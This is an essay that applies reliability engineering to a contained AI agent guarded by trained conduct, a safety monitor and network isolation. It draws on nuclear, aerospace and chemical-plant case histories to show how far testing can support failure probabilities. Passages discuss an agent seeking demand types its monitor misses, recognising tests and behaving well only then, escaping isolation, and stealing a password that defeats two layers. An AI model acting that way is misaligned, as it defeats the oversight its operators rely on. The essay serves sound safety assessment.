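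Testing can still settle more modest claims. The Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain has emergency shutdown software, backed up by a simpler hardware system. According to Bishop and colleagues, the software was originally required to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, and in the early 1990s experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. The reviewers went back to the safety case for the whole plant and found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough. The plant could not have relied on this weaker claim without the hardware backup, which they trusted more. Regulators accepted the new figure based on the quality of the development work and analysis of the program. Engineers ran extensive tests with realistic demands only after the reactor was licensed, and these supported the figure with high confidence.

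### Stating only the beliefs one can defend

Littlewood and Strigini's even chance depends on what counts as little prior knowledge. Someone who treats every failure rate as equally plausible starts out almost certain that the system is very bad. If she instead spreads her belief evenly over orders of magnitude, with no lower limit, she becomes almost certain that a system that has not failed in testing never will. Either starting point could be described as little prior knowledge. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when a test produces few or no failures, extra assumptions of this kind can lead to "dangerously unsound reasoning".

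Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor avoid choosing a complete prior distribution. She states only the prior beliefs she can defend, for example that she is 99 per cent sure the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below a certain figure. Infinitely many distributions fit that statement. She finds the one that gives the most pessimistic answer to her question and reports that answer.

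Failure-free testing often proves much less than people expect, because a small chance that a system is far less safe than claimed can account for most of the risk. Strigini (2025) gave an example in a talk. Suppose 90 per cent of newly certified airliner models have an accident at most once in 10 million flights, and the other 10 per cent have one every hundred flights. Somebody who boards a new model without knowing which kind it is accepts a risk of about 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. Making the good models a thousand times safer would barely change that risk.

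Bishop and colleagues worked through the same problem for an expert who is 99 per cent sure that a pfd is below 0.0005. In the worst case that fits this belief, she gives 99 per cent probability to a pfd of exactly 0.0005 and 1 per cent to a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then about 0.0105, or 21 times her 0.0005 bound. Fifty demands without a failure bring this worst-case chance down to 0.00057, because they rule out a system that always fails and make other very bad ones unlikely. Further testing can lower it only slightly. It never falls below 0.0005, however many demands the system passes, because she has stated no belief in any lower pfd.

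She can reach a lower figure if she gives some probability to the system having no faults. Bishop and colleagues think experts can defend that belief about a simple design with a formal proof more easily than they can defend a tiny pfd for a complicated one. Of the agent's three layers, only the isolation could support such a belief. An engineer might reasonably believe that there is no cable or radio, but nobody can be very confident that an agent's training has no flaws.

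Strong prior beliefs can also shorten the testing. Under the classical bound, a self-driving car must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as the average American driver. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports that a conservative Bayesian analysis reduces this to 69 million miles, but only if the assessor starts out 90 per cent sure that the car is a hundred times safer than the target. The assessor needs separate evidence for that belief.

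### When the tests resemble one another

A hundred thousand wordings of one attack on the monitor may amount to a single test. Salako and Zhao model this dependence between tests with a second unknown, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If it equals the pfd, the tests are independent. If it equals 1, the layer either passes every test or fails every test, and the chance of a clean run is 1 − pfd however many tests there are. In that case, a monitor with a pfd of 1 in 10,000 would pass a billion tests with probability 0.9999, and one with a pfd of 1 in 10 would pass them with probability 0.9.

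In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao allow the assessor to be unsure whether her tests are independent, and again take the worst case. In one example, a system passes 100,000 tests. If the assessor is certain the tests were independent, she can claim with 99 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below 0.000047. If she sees a 0.35 per cent chance that they were positively correlated, the bound rises to 0.1, about two thousand times higher.

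Her confidence in a given bound can rise as clean tests accumulate, peak, and then fall towards zero. This is because any fixed failure probability above zero makes a long enough clean run unlikely, while perfectly correlated tests can explain a run of any length. The fall is partly a product of the method, because the worst case assumes that the system is no better than the target its engineers aimed at, and most people would take a very long clean run as a sign that it is better. But the explanations behind the fall are realistic. The tests may all be easy, or the program that marks them may miss failures, and running more of the same tests would expose neither problem.

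If the assessor thinks the system may be free of faults, her confidence levels off instead of collapsing. By Salako and Zhao's formula, if she gives 70 per cent probability to a faultless system and 5 per cent to correlated tests, she will never be more than about 93 per cent confident. To go beyond that, she needs a different kind of evidence. Oddly, a few failures early in a long run can help, because they show that the tests are not all alike and that the testers can recognise a failure.

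### Letting safe operation pay for more

People who introduce a risky system often start small and expand its use as it operates without mishaps. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini call this bootstrapping and calculate how much expansion a clean record can justify. They estimate the probability of getting through a set amount of future operation without a mishap, rather than the probability of failure on demand. The only prior belief they require is the probability that the system has no dangerous faults.

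Suppose this probability is 0.9. After a period of operation without failure, the worst case is a system with a moderate fault, because a severe fault would probably have shown itself already and a very slight one would probably stay hidden for a long time. Even then, the chance of running without failure for a further period five times as long is 94 per cent. That further period lengthens as the failure-free record grows.

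The allowance is an amount of operation, so a growing fleet uses it up faster. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, the fleet will complete five times its past operation in only about one and a half times as long as it has already been running. AI agents can multiply much faster than cars. If a hundred copies run safely for a year and the operators then run ten thousand, an allowance of 500 copy-years lasts 18 days.

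Bootstrapping helps much less when a mishap would be fatal. Suppose there is a small initial probability d that the system has a fault, and a probability u that such a fault causes no disaster in a given period. The probability that the system gets through one period safely and then causes a disaster in the next, equally long period is d × u × (1 − u), which is at most d/4. So in the worst case, a year without a disaster limits the risk in the following year to a quarter of d. Operators who want that risk below one in a million must start with a d of no more than four in a million, and no small-scale trial can establish that. Bishop and colleagues make a similar point about long horizons, where confidence has to rest mostly on prior beliefs.

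### What voids the count

All these calculations treat n demands as n trials of one system with one failure probability, so retraining the agent resets its count to zero. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that each new version of a self-driving car's software needs some road testing of its own. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) reviews methods for carrying some evidence across a change. Some of these methods require grounds for believing that the change was an improvement, which is what the operators of a retrained agent are trying to find out. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini note that nobody can estimate a safety monitor's effectiveness separately from the vehicle it watches, so retraining the agent also resets the monitor's count.

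A new mix of demands can undermine test evidence as much as a new version can. Suppose the monitor catches every ordinary demand but misses one in ten of a rare kind, which makes up one demand in a thousand. Its pfd is then 1 in 10,000. If new customers give the agent work in which a third of the demands are of that kind, the pfd rises to 1 in 30. Car makers can assume that the weather doesn't depend on their software's weaknesses, but an agent looking for a way past the monitor may choose the rare kind every time, which would raise the pfd to 1 in 10.

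Operators can notice some of these changes if they keep good logs. Salako and Muhammad describe recording every decision by a car's safety monitor together with the software version, the inputs and the driving conditions. They also point out that if the monitor intervenes and nothing bad happens, the safe outcome doesn't show that the intervention was needed, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. If a log shows how many failures occurred but not whether they were missed dangers or false alarms, an assessor may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion while believing she has allowed for the worst.

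The count also fails if the system behaves differently under test. Suppose the agent recognises nine tests in ten, as some current models sometimes can, and behaves well whenever it does. Then only about thirty of 299 clean tests are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the bound on its pfd is closer to 1 in 10 than 1 in 100. If it recognises every test, the tests give no bound at all. The operators cannot correct for this unless they know how often the agent recognises a test, which they cannot learn from a clean record.

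### Records that only survivors can read

People usually survive ordinary failures and can record them, but nobody would be left to record human extinction. Humanity's record would therefore contain no extinction however dangerous the past had been. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) called the resulting bias an "anthropic shadow". They were mainly concerned with estimates from the geological record of how often asteroids or giant volcanic eruptions threaten life.

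Suppose a certain kind of disaster happens in a given age with probability P, and that our ancestors would survive it with probability Q. The chance of a world with survivors and no disaster is 1 − P, and the chance of a world with survivors and a disaster is PQ. Among worlds with survivors, then, the share with a disaster in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is one half and Q is one tenth, the share is 1 in 11. Survivors who judge the disaster's probability by its frequency in their own past will underestimate it by a factor of more than five. As Q approaches zero, the disaster disappears from their records.

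Critics accept this arithmetic but dispute what survivors should conclude from it. Suppose someone thinks a danger is equally likely to carry a 10 per cent or a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year. Her chance of surviving 20 years is 12 per cent under the first hypothesis and 98 per cent under the second. If she survives and treats that as ordinary evidence, the probability of the worse hypothesis falls from 50 to 11 per cent. If she reasons that she could not have observed anything else, it stays at 50 per cent. In 2023 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor argued that neither of the main rules philosophers use for reasoning from their own existence supports the anthropic shadow.

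The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad supports the critics. A prisoner hears fifty marksmen fire and finds himself alive. He could never have observed his own death, yet he has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. The agent's operators are in a similar position, because they were alive before the danger began and could have written down in advance what they would conclude if they survived. The case is less clear for dangers older than humanity, since nobody was there beforehand to make a prediction.

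Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019) applied the zero-failure reasoning to the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. They concluded that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, because at that rate our species would have had only a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long. They also tested several models of survivorship bias and judged that it was unlikely to change their bounds much. They gave no such bounds for dangers that our ancestors never faced.

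Even if the critics are entirely right, the record for those dangers is short. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If those 81 years were independent tests of an unchanging world, we could say with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly chance of nuclear war is at most about 3.6 per cent. At that upper limit, nuclear war within the next twenty years would be slightly more likely than not.

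## Setting a numerical target for each layer

Testing can support a claimed failure probability of 1 in 100 far more easily than a probability of 1 in a million. Engineers therefore often start with the overall risk they would tolerate and divide it among the layers, so that each layer's target is modest enough to check.

The probabilities of different routes to a disaster add up, so someone who tolerates a total risk of one in a million could allow each of ten routes one in ten million. Along a single route, the failure probabilities of the layers multiply if the layers fail independently.

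Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, reports that the staff of the US Atomic Energy Commission set an informal goal of one in a million for the probability of a major accident, and allowed any single scenario a tenth of that. They did this during a long dispute about reactors that might fail to shut down in an emergency. Wellock adds that nobody could verify such figures, because doing so would take generations of operating experience.

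### Credit for each layer in a chemical plant

Chemical companies divide risk among layers with a method called layer of protection analysis, which became widespread after an American engineering body published a guide to it in 2001. The analyst takes one accident at a time and starts with how often something sets it off. Suppose the cooling of a pressure vessel fails about once in five years. An operator who hears the alarm should stop the process, and the analyst assumes that he fails one time in ten. A relief valve should then release the pressure, and it fails one time in 100. The frequency of an explosion is

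0.2 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0002 per year

or once in 5,000 years. If the company tolerates one such explosion in a million years, it is short by a factor of 200. It has to add another layer, such as an automatic shutdown, with a pfd of at most 1 in 200.

The analyst gives credit to a safeguard only if it could stop the accident by itself, works independently of the original fault and of the other layers, and can be tested. If the failed cooling controller also sounds the alarm, the operator's response to that alarm gets no credit. The credits are usually round numbers based on industry's experience with many similar valves and alarms.

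The international standard IEC 61508 sorts automatic safety functions into four safety integrity levels. The table's last column applies the zero-failure rule to the weaker end of each level's band.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Clean tests to support the weaker limit (95 per cent confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 29 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 299 |
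| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 2,995 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 29,956 |

These bands are for functions that have to act no more than once a year. For functions that act more often, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour. Level 1, the lowest level, allows at most one in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If a monitor for the AI agent faces ten demands a day and fails on 1 in 100, its pfd is at the better end of level 1, but it fails every ten days on average, about 400 times the hourly limit for that level.

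Engineers who follow the standard calculate probabilities only for random hardware failures. They address design errors, which include every software fault, with prescribed development and checking techniques that are stricter at higher levels. A team that completes the list for level 3 has followed good practice but has not measured a pfd below 1 in 1,000. An agent's trained conduct has no parts that wear out, so nearly all of its failures would be of the kind the standard does not quantify.

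### Two goals for a reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits the health risk that a nuclear plant may add for its neighbours. In practice, engineers mostly use two substitutes, which EPRI, the industry's research institute, describes as much easier to estimate. The first is the frequency of core damage, which should average less than once per 10,000 reactor-years, according to lecture notes by Kadak (2008). The second is the frequency of a large early release, in which much radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave. Its usual limit is once per 100,000 reactor-years.

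Together the two figures imply a target for the containment building. A reactor that only just meets the core damage goal will meet the release goal only if its containment fails in at most one core damage accident in ten. But a reactor that damages its core once in 100,000 years would meet the release goal even if its containment never worked. A regulator who wants both layers to be reliable has to set a goal for each, because a reactor with one strong layer and one weak one can still meet a goal for the final harm.

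In 1997, advisers to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommended making it a fundamental goal to limit core damage, according to George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer at MIT, who recalled this at a later meeting of the Commission's advisory committee. The Commission's staff (1999) thought the change unnecessary because an existing lower-ranking objective already covered core damage.

The staff also explained that the goals apply to the mean of an analyst's estimates, which reflects uncertainty but does not show how large it is. Suppose an analyst assigns a 90 per cent probability to a core damage frequency of once in 100,000 years and 10 per cent to once in 1,000 years. The mean is about once in 9,200 years, which misses the goal of once in 10,000, even though the plant is probably ten times better than the goal requires.

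### Where effort pays

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), apply the same multiplication to the whole species. In their model a danger has to get past three layers to cause extinction. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and rebuild. If the danger gets past prevention with probability c, then past response with probability g, and then past resilience with probability e, the chance of extinction is

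p = c × g × e

Halving c, g or e halves p, so the people spending the money should compare proportional improvements. Suppose c is 10 per cent, g is 50 per cent and e is 2 per cent, which makes p 1 in 1,000. Taking one percentage point off g lowers p by 2 per cent, taking it off c lowers p by 10 per cent, and taking it off e lowers p by 50 per cent.

Halving a layer's probability of failure is often hard when that probability is close to 1. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, hardly anything can keep the damage local, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies instead. They recommend dividing a large budget among all three layers when each has a fair chance of working, because the cheap improvements to any one layer soon run out. If each further halving in a layer cost the same as the one before, the whole budget should instead go to the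 layer where halving was cheapest.

They did not model interactions between layers. In their example, traffic restrictions during a pandemic might slow the research that would make the disease survivable, so a better response would weaken resilience.

All of the layers containing the AI agent belong to prevention in this scheme. Treating their joint failure as the end of humanity means setting g and e to 1. If people had a 99 per cent chance of stopping or surviving an escaped agent, the operators could meet the same extinction target with containment that was a hundred times more likely to fail. But they would need evidence for the 99 per cent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also point out that a deliberate opponent might anticipate people's plans for survival.

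### Three layers at 1 in 100

If the operators give each of the agent's three layers the same target of 1 in 100, they need 299 demands without a failure for each layer, or 897 in total. Targets of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 have the same product but need 3,323 such demands in total.

The operators need different evidence for each layer. For the trained conduct, they need 299 unrelated occasions on which the agent could have taken a harmful action. These occasions must occur in the same mix as in real work, and the agent must not have recognised them as tests. For the monitor, they need 299 episodes in which an agent's training had already failed. For the isolation, they need 299 escape attempts by an agent that had already got past the monitor.

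In ordinary operation, the later layers face far fewer demands than the first. If each layer is exactly as good as its target, the isolation layer takes about eight years to face 299 demands, as long as a direct test of the overall goal would take. Dividing the target among layers therefore reduces testing only if the operators can produce the later layers' demands artificially, and the quality of the evidence then depends on how closely the artificial demands match real ones.

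A chemical engineer would also object that the operators' overall goal is a probability per demand, not a frequency. At a thousand demands a day, it allows a joint failure about every three years. To reduce that to once in a million years, three equal layers would each need a pfd of about 1 in 7,000, and showing this would take about 21,000 tests of each layer without a failure. Even one chance in a million per year, with 8 billion lives at stake, means an expected 8,000 deaths a year. Planners have also used the customary one-in-a-million target for the release of a particle from a Mars sample, but custom is a weak reason to apply it to extinction.

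### How the Reactor Safety Study's numbers fared

The nuclear industry used the figure of one in a million long before anyone calculated it. Government advisers asked for that level of assurance in 1950, and officials repeated the figure in 1957 based on a poll of experts. Attempts at better estimates differed widely. In the 1960s a contractor working from limited operating data could rule out only accidents more frequent than one in 500 years of operation, while a second estimate ranged from one in 100 million years to one in 10 million billion years. Wellock reports that General Electric put the chance of a failed emergency shutdown below 1 in 400 trillion. Regulators put the chance that a shutdown system would fail at about 1 in 1,000.

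The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear plant. Norman Rasmussen of MIT led a team of about sixty people, who combined event tree and fault tree diagrams. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and follows it forward through the layers that should stop it. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of a layer to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. With a failure rate for every part, an analyst can calculate the probability of each path to a meltdown and add up the results.

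Rasmussen had won approval for the study in 1973 with a rough estimate that the chance of a serious accident was one in a million. The 1974 draft put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 17,000 a year, which the final version rounded to 1 in 20,000. Small leaks, human errors and faults that disabled several safeguards together contributed most to this risk, more than the large pipe breaks that designers had planned for.

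After complaints from Congress, the Commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound and the effort honest. They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bounds were "greatly understated". They blamed thin data, faulty statistics and an inability to quantify common-cause failures, in which several layers fail for the same reason. They added that no analyst can prove that a set of trees includes every route to disaster. In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed with a television interviewer that the findings might be right but that no one could measure whether they were.

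In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement that the Commission no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. Staff could still use the method to compare accident sequences.

Ten weeks later the core melted at Three Mile Island. A small loss of cooling water was made worse by human error, a kind of accident that the study had ranked high. Lewis and colleagues had complained the previous autumn that the Commission's research and regulation did not adequately reflect that ranking.

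The industry thought the reviewers had been too harsh. *WASH-1400* (1981), an American Nuclear Society abstract, cites an industry finding that the bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily by a great deal. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* found that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12, but also that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13, which supports Lewis on the point he cared about most. The factor of 12 now looks doubtful, at least if it applies to core melts, because it would put the true rate near 1 in 240,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, the chance of even one melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years of American operation would have been about 2 per cent.

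### One in 100 or one in 100,000

NASA lost the Space Shuttle *Challenger* and its crew of seven in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the loss, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a vehicle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. He noted that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

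The 24 earlier flights were too few to establish the failure rate. Even at a rate of 1 in 100, there is a 79 per cent chance of 24 flights without a loss, and the zero-failure rule gives an upper bound of only about 1 in 8. Better evidence came from a safety officer's count of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of other solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fair for mature designs and guessed that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. The Shuttle used two such rockets on every flight, which doubled the risk from them.

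NASA managers said that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. With any numerical target, there is a risk that a figure set as a requirement will later be reported as an estimate.

Estimates for the main engines showed the same spread. The manufacturer's engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at 1 in 300, and NASA's management at 1 in 100,000. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. Aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA had come to count only a blade that broke completely. No engine had yet failed by NASA's definition.

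The Shuttle eventually flew 135 times, and NASA lost two vehicles. The chance of at least two losses was about 39 per cent if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was right, and less than one in a million if the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was right.

### The case for ranking weaknesses

In *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, Apostolakis (2003) replied to critics who use such figures to argue against the whole practice. He argued that analysts do these assessments to learn how a system can fail and which failures matter most, and that experienced analysts grow more suspicious as the reported probabilities get lower. He also argued that decision-makers should never rely on the results alone and that independent experts should review them first.

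His best evidence is what the studies found. Engineers using an older, qualitative method had listed 313 ways the Shuttle's auxiliary power units could fail and marked 106 as critical. A quantitative study showed that 20 scenarios accounted for 99 per cent of the chance of losing the vehicle or crew, and two of those 20 were missing from the critical list. At a chemical weapons incinerator under construction in Tooele, Utah, analysts found that vapour could build up in an airlock and ignite. The builders added a vent before anyone was hurt, which is unusual among improvements in aviation and nuclear power.

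Apostolakis also reported an early risk assessment of the Shuttle that put the chance of losing the vehicle between 1 in 230 and 1 in 76 per flight, with 90 per cent confidence. By 2003 NASA had lost two in 113 flights. That rate is slightly worse than 1 in 76, but chance could easily explain the difference, so the careful calculation was far more accurate than the managers' declaration.

A ranking stays the same if errors affect every estimate equally, but it can mislead if the analyst has misjudged one layer much more than the rest. Apostolakis conceded that risk assessments handle software failures, design errors and an organisation's attitude to safety badly or not at all. Two of the agent's three layers are software, and their estimates would be much less reliable than the estimate for a missing network cable. The operators could still learn a lot by drawing the event tree and asking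 what would have to go wrong at each branch. But a ranking only tells them which weaknesses to repair first. To decide whether to run the agent, they also need some idea of the total risk.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A safety calculation gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to drop the assumption. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

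P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and that if it is, the disaster has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flawed argument adds one in a million to the one in a billion the report calculated, so the reader's estimate is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's.

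A 1 in 1,000 chance that an argument is flawed is an optimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They distinguish flaws in an argument's underlying theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, and in the calculations. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the physicists understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

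Their main example is the fear that a particle collider might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One safety analysis used an argument of about thirty steps to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one. The argument did contain an error, because the analysts had relied on the Earth's survival without allowing for survivorship bias, and the collider ran for five years before anybody noticed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of collider risks below 1 in 10^40, but once the first term is that small, the total depends entirely on the second.

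Ord and colleagues argue that when the claimed probability is close to zero, doubt about the argument is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because almost any alternative is higher. They calculate that even if their own paper is 90 per cent likely to be wrong, the one-in-a-billion estimate still rises to about one in ten million.

P(X | not A), the risk that remains if the argument fails, is hard to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea of its value for colliders. It should be close to the risk a sensible person would have estimated without the argument, because a flawed safety argument does not make the activity itself more dangerous. When physicists repaired the collider argument, the new bound on the risk was one in a trillion per year, lower than the old one.

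The correction matters more for the agent, because people have independent reasons to think it dangerous. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that it recognised its tests, and that joint failure would then happen on 1 in 1,000 demands. That possibility adds 50 in a million to the operators' claim of one in a million, for an overall estimate of about 51 in a million. A fourth layer at 1 in 100, supported by the same tests, would cut the operators' figure a hundredfold but might barely reduce the added 50. A second, independent argument would help more. Physicists assessing black holes at a later collider argued that any such holes would evaporate, and that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge. They also argued that if both claims were wrong, the survival of dense stars would still rule out a hole that could quickly consume the Earth.

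### Numerical thresholds for AI

Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, recommended defence in depth to AI developers and named the chemical industry's layered analysis as a precedent. Their frameworks help developers find missing safeguards rather than estimate how often existing ones would fail.

Most developers have set thresholds for what a model can do, such as giving someone real help to make a biological weapon, and have promised stronger safeguards once a model crosses them. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended that companies state how much risk is acceptable and use that figure to choose the capability thresholds. They would still base most decisions on capabilities, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. *A Frontier AI Risk Management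 Framework* (2025), by Siméon Campos and colleagues, goes further and uses the tolerable risk, preferably stated as a number, to set requirements for safeguards. The developer works out how strong its safeguards must be at each level of capability to keep the remaining risk below the tolerable level, which is close to what a chemical engineer does.

Regulators have not required such a number. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers who sign it to define measurable tiers of risk in advance, but it lets them define the tiers by capability, without stating a probability of harm. None of the safety frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in 2025 gave both a probability of failure on demand (pfd) for each safeguard and a target for the combined figure.

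One objection to numerical targets is that nobody has objective probabilities for AI disasters. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that people who must choose have to rely on rough expert judgement. That is a fair reason to estimate the total risk, but a weaker one for assigning a precise figure to each layer, since the product of three rough guesses can look like a measurement.

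The company xAI came closest to setting a target for a single layer. Under its August 2025 framework, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons, before it could be released. For loss of control, the framework required a model to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. By the zero-failure rule, 59 tests without a failure are enough to support a figure of 1 in 20. But people can rephrase a refused query and try again. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 20 chance of success, 14 attempts would give them slightly better than even odds of getting an answer.

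## Why layers fail together and how to measure it

Multiplying failure probabilities makes layered containment look easy to validate. Supporting a failure probability of one in a million directly takes about 3 million tests without a failure. Supporting 1 in 100 for each of three layers takes only about 900 in total, and multiplying the three probabilities seems to give the same one in a million. Downer (2009) argues in *When Failure is an Option* that this is part of the appeal of redundancy, the use of backups that can each do the same job. Redundancy lets engineers demonstrate on paper a reliability they could never observe in a laboratory.

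Combining the results lowers confidence, because each set of tests leaves a 5 per cent doubt about its layer and the doubts add up. The operators can therefore be only 85 per cent confident that all three layers meet their targets. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives the rule for a pair of layers as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Only 109 more clean tests of each layer, 408 instead of 299, bring the joint confidence back to 95 per cent. The product of the three targets is also a safer claim than the 85 per cent suggests, because layers that beat their targets can make up for one that narrowly misses.

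All of this assumes that the layers fail independently. Each test involves only one layer, so the results cannot show whether the layers fail on the same demands. The same 900 results would be consistent with failures that never coincide, which would make a joint failure impossible, and with failures that always coincide, which would produce a joint failure once in 100 demands. Without assuming independence, we can claim only that the three layers fail together no more often than the most reliable layer fails, which is 1 in 100, so the remaining factor of 10,000 comes entirely from that assumption.

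Engineers can test the layers together and count joint failures, but Downer points out that they then face the same practical limits that redundancy was supposed to avoid. The agent's operators would again need to test 3 million demands. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to programs that vote. They also judged the subjective arguments for independence too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

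### One cause for several failures

The simplest way to put a number on dependence is the beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers have used since the 1970s. It divides each layer's failures into those peculiar to that layer and a shared fraction, β, whose causes disable every layer at once. If each layer has a pfd of p, three layers fail together with a probability of about

βp + ((1 − β)p)³

Suppose p is 1 in 100 and β is 5 per cent. Then the first term is 0.0005 and the second is below one in a million, so the layers fail together on about 5 demands in 10,000, or 500 times the operators' target. A fourth layer would shrink only the second term. Guidance published with IEC 61508 suggests values of β between about 0.5 and 10 per cent for hardware, and even at 0.5 per cent the joint failure rate would be about 50 times the target.

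β would have to be below 1 in 10,000 to meet the target. To show that with 95 per cent confidence, the operators would need to examine 30,000 failures of a layer and find none that the other layers shared. At one failure per 100 demands, collecting them would take 3 million demands, as many as the direct test would need.

Shared causes of failure can be hard to foresee. In 1982 a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean, and all four engines stopped until it had descended out of the cloud. Downer reports that the industry had considered the failure of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. The Ariane 5 rocket lost both its guidance computers on its first flight in 1996 because they ran the same software, which failed on a number too large for it to handle. On one Lockheed L-1011, the same mechanics had serviced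 all three engines and left the oil seals off each.

Engineers try to avoid shared causes of failure by giving backups different designs. This helps, but the different designs still operate in the same environment. In Downer's example, a 20-pound swan will strain any engine built to withstand birds of up to 4 pounds, whoever designed it.

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had thirteen emergency diesel generators. If twelve generators each failed 1 time in 100 when needed, independently of the others, all twelve would fail together 1 time in 10^24. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and the generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, the tsunami from the same earthquake reached the plant. The water rose to about 14 metres, but the owners had prepared for about 6. It flooded the basements that held most of the generators, much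 of the switchgear that distributed their power, and many of the batteries that were the last reserve. Two air-cooled generators higher up stayed dry, but they depended on switchgear that the water had ruined. Three reactors melted down. Only one generator kept supplying power, which saved reactors 5 and 6.

Routine starting tests on dry days could not have revealed this weakness, because the earthquake that created the need for the generators also caused the flood that stopped them. The agent's operators can look for similar links by tracing what each layer depends on. If one administrator's account can both switch off the monitor and reconnect the network, an agent that steals the password defeats two layers at once. If the monitor and the agent are versions of the same model, a gap in their training data may affect both.

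### Demands that are hard for every layer

Layers can also fail together when they share no parts, staff or data. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modelled programs that different people write to the same specification without ever communicating. For each possible input x, let θ(x) be the share of all such programs that would fail on it. If somebody picks two programs at random and gives both the input x, they both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in real use gives

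P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product of the two programs' failure probabilities. The second measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. When one program fails, the input was probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

Suppose a tenth of demands are hard, and each layer fails on a tenth of those and never on the rest. Each layer then has a pfd of 1 in 100. Two layers fail together on 1 demand in 1,000, ten times as often as if their failures were independent, and three fail together on 1 in 10,000. Each layer has the same pfd of 1 in 100 in every row of the table below, so it would do equally well in a separate test.

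| Share of demands that are hard | Each layer's failure rate on hard demands | Joint failure of three layers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
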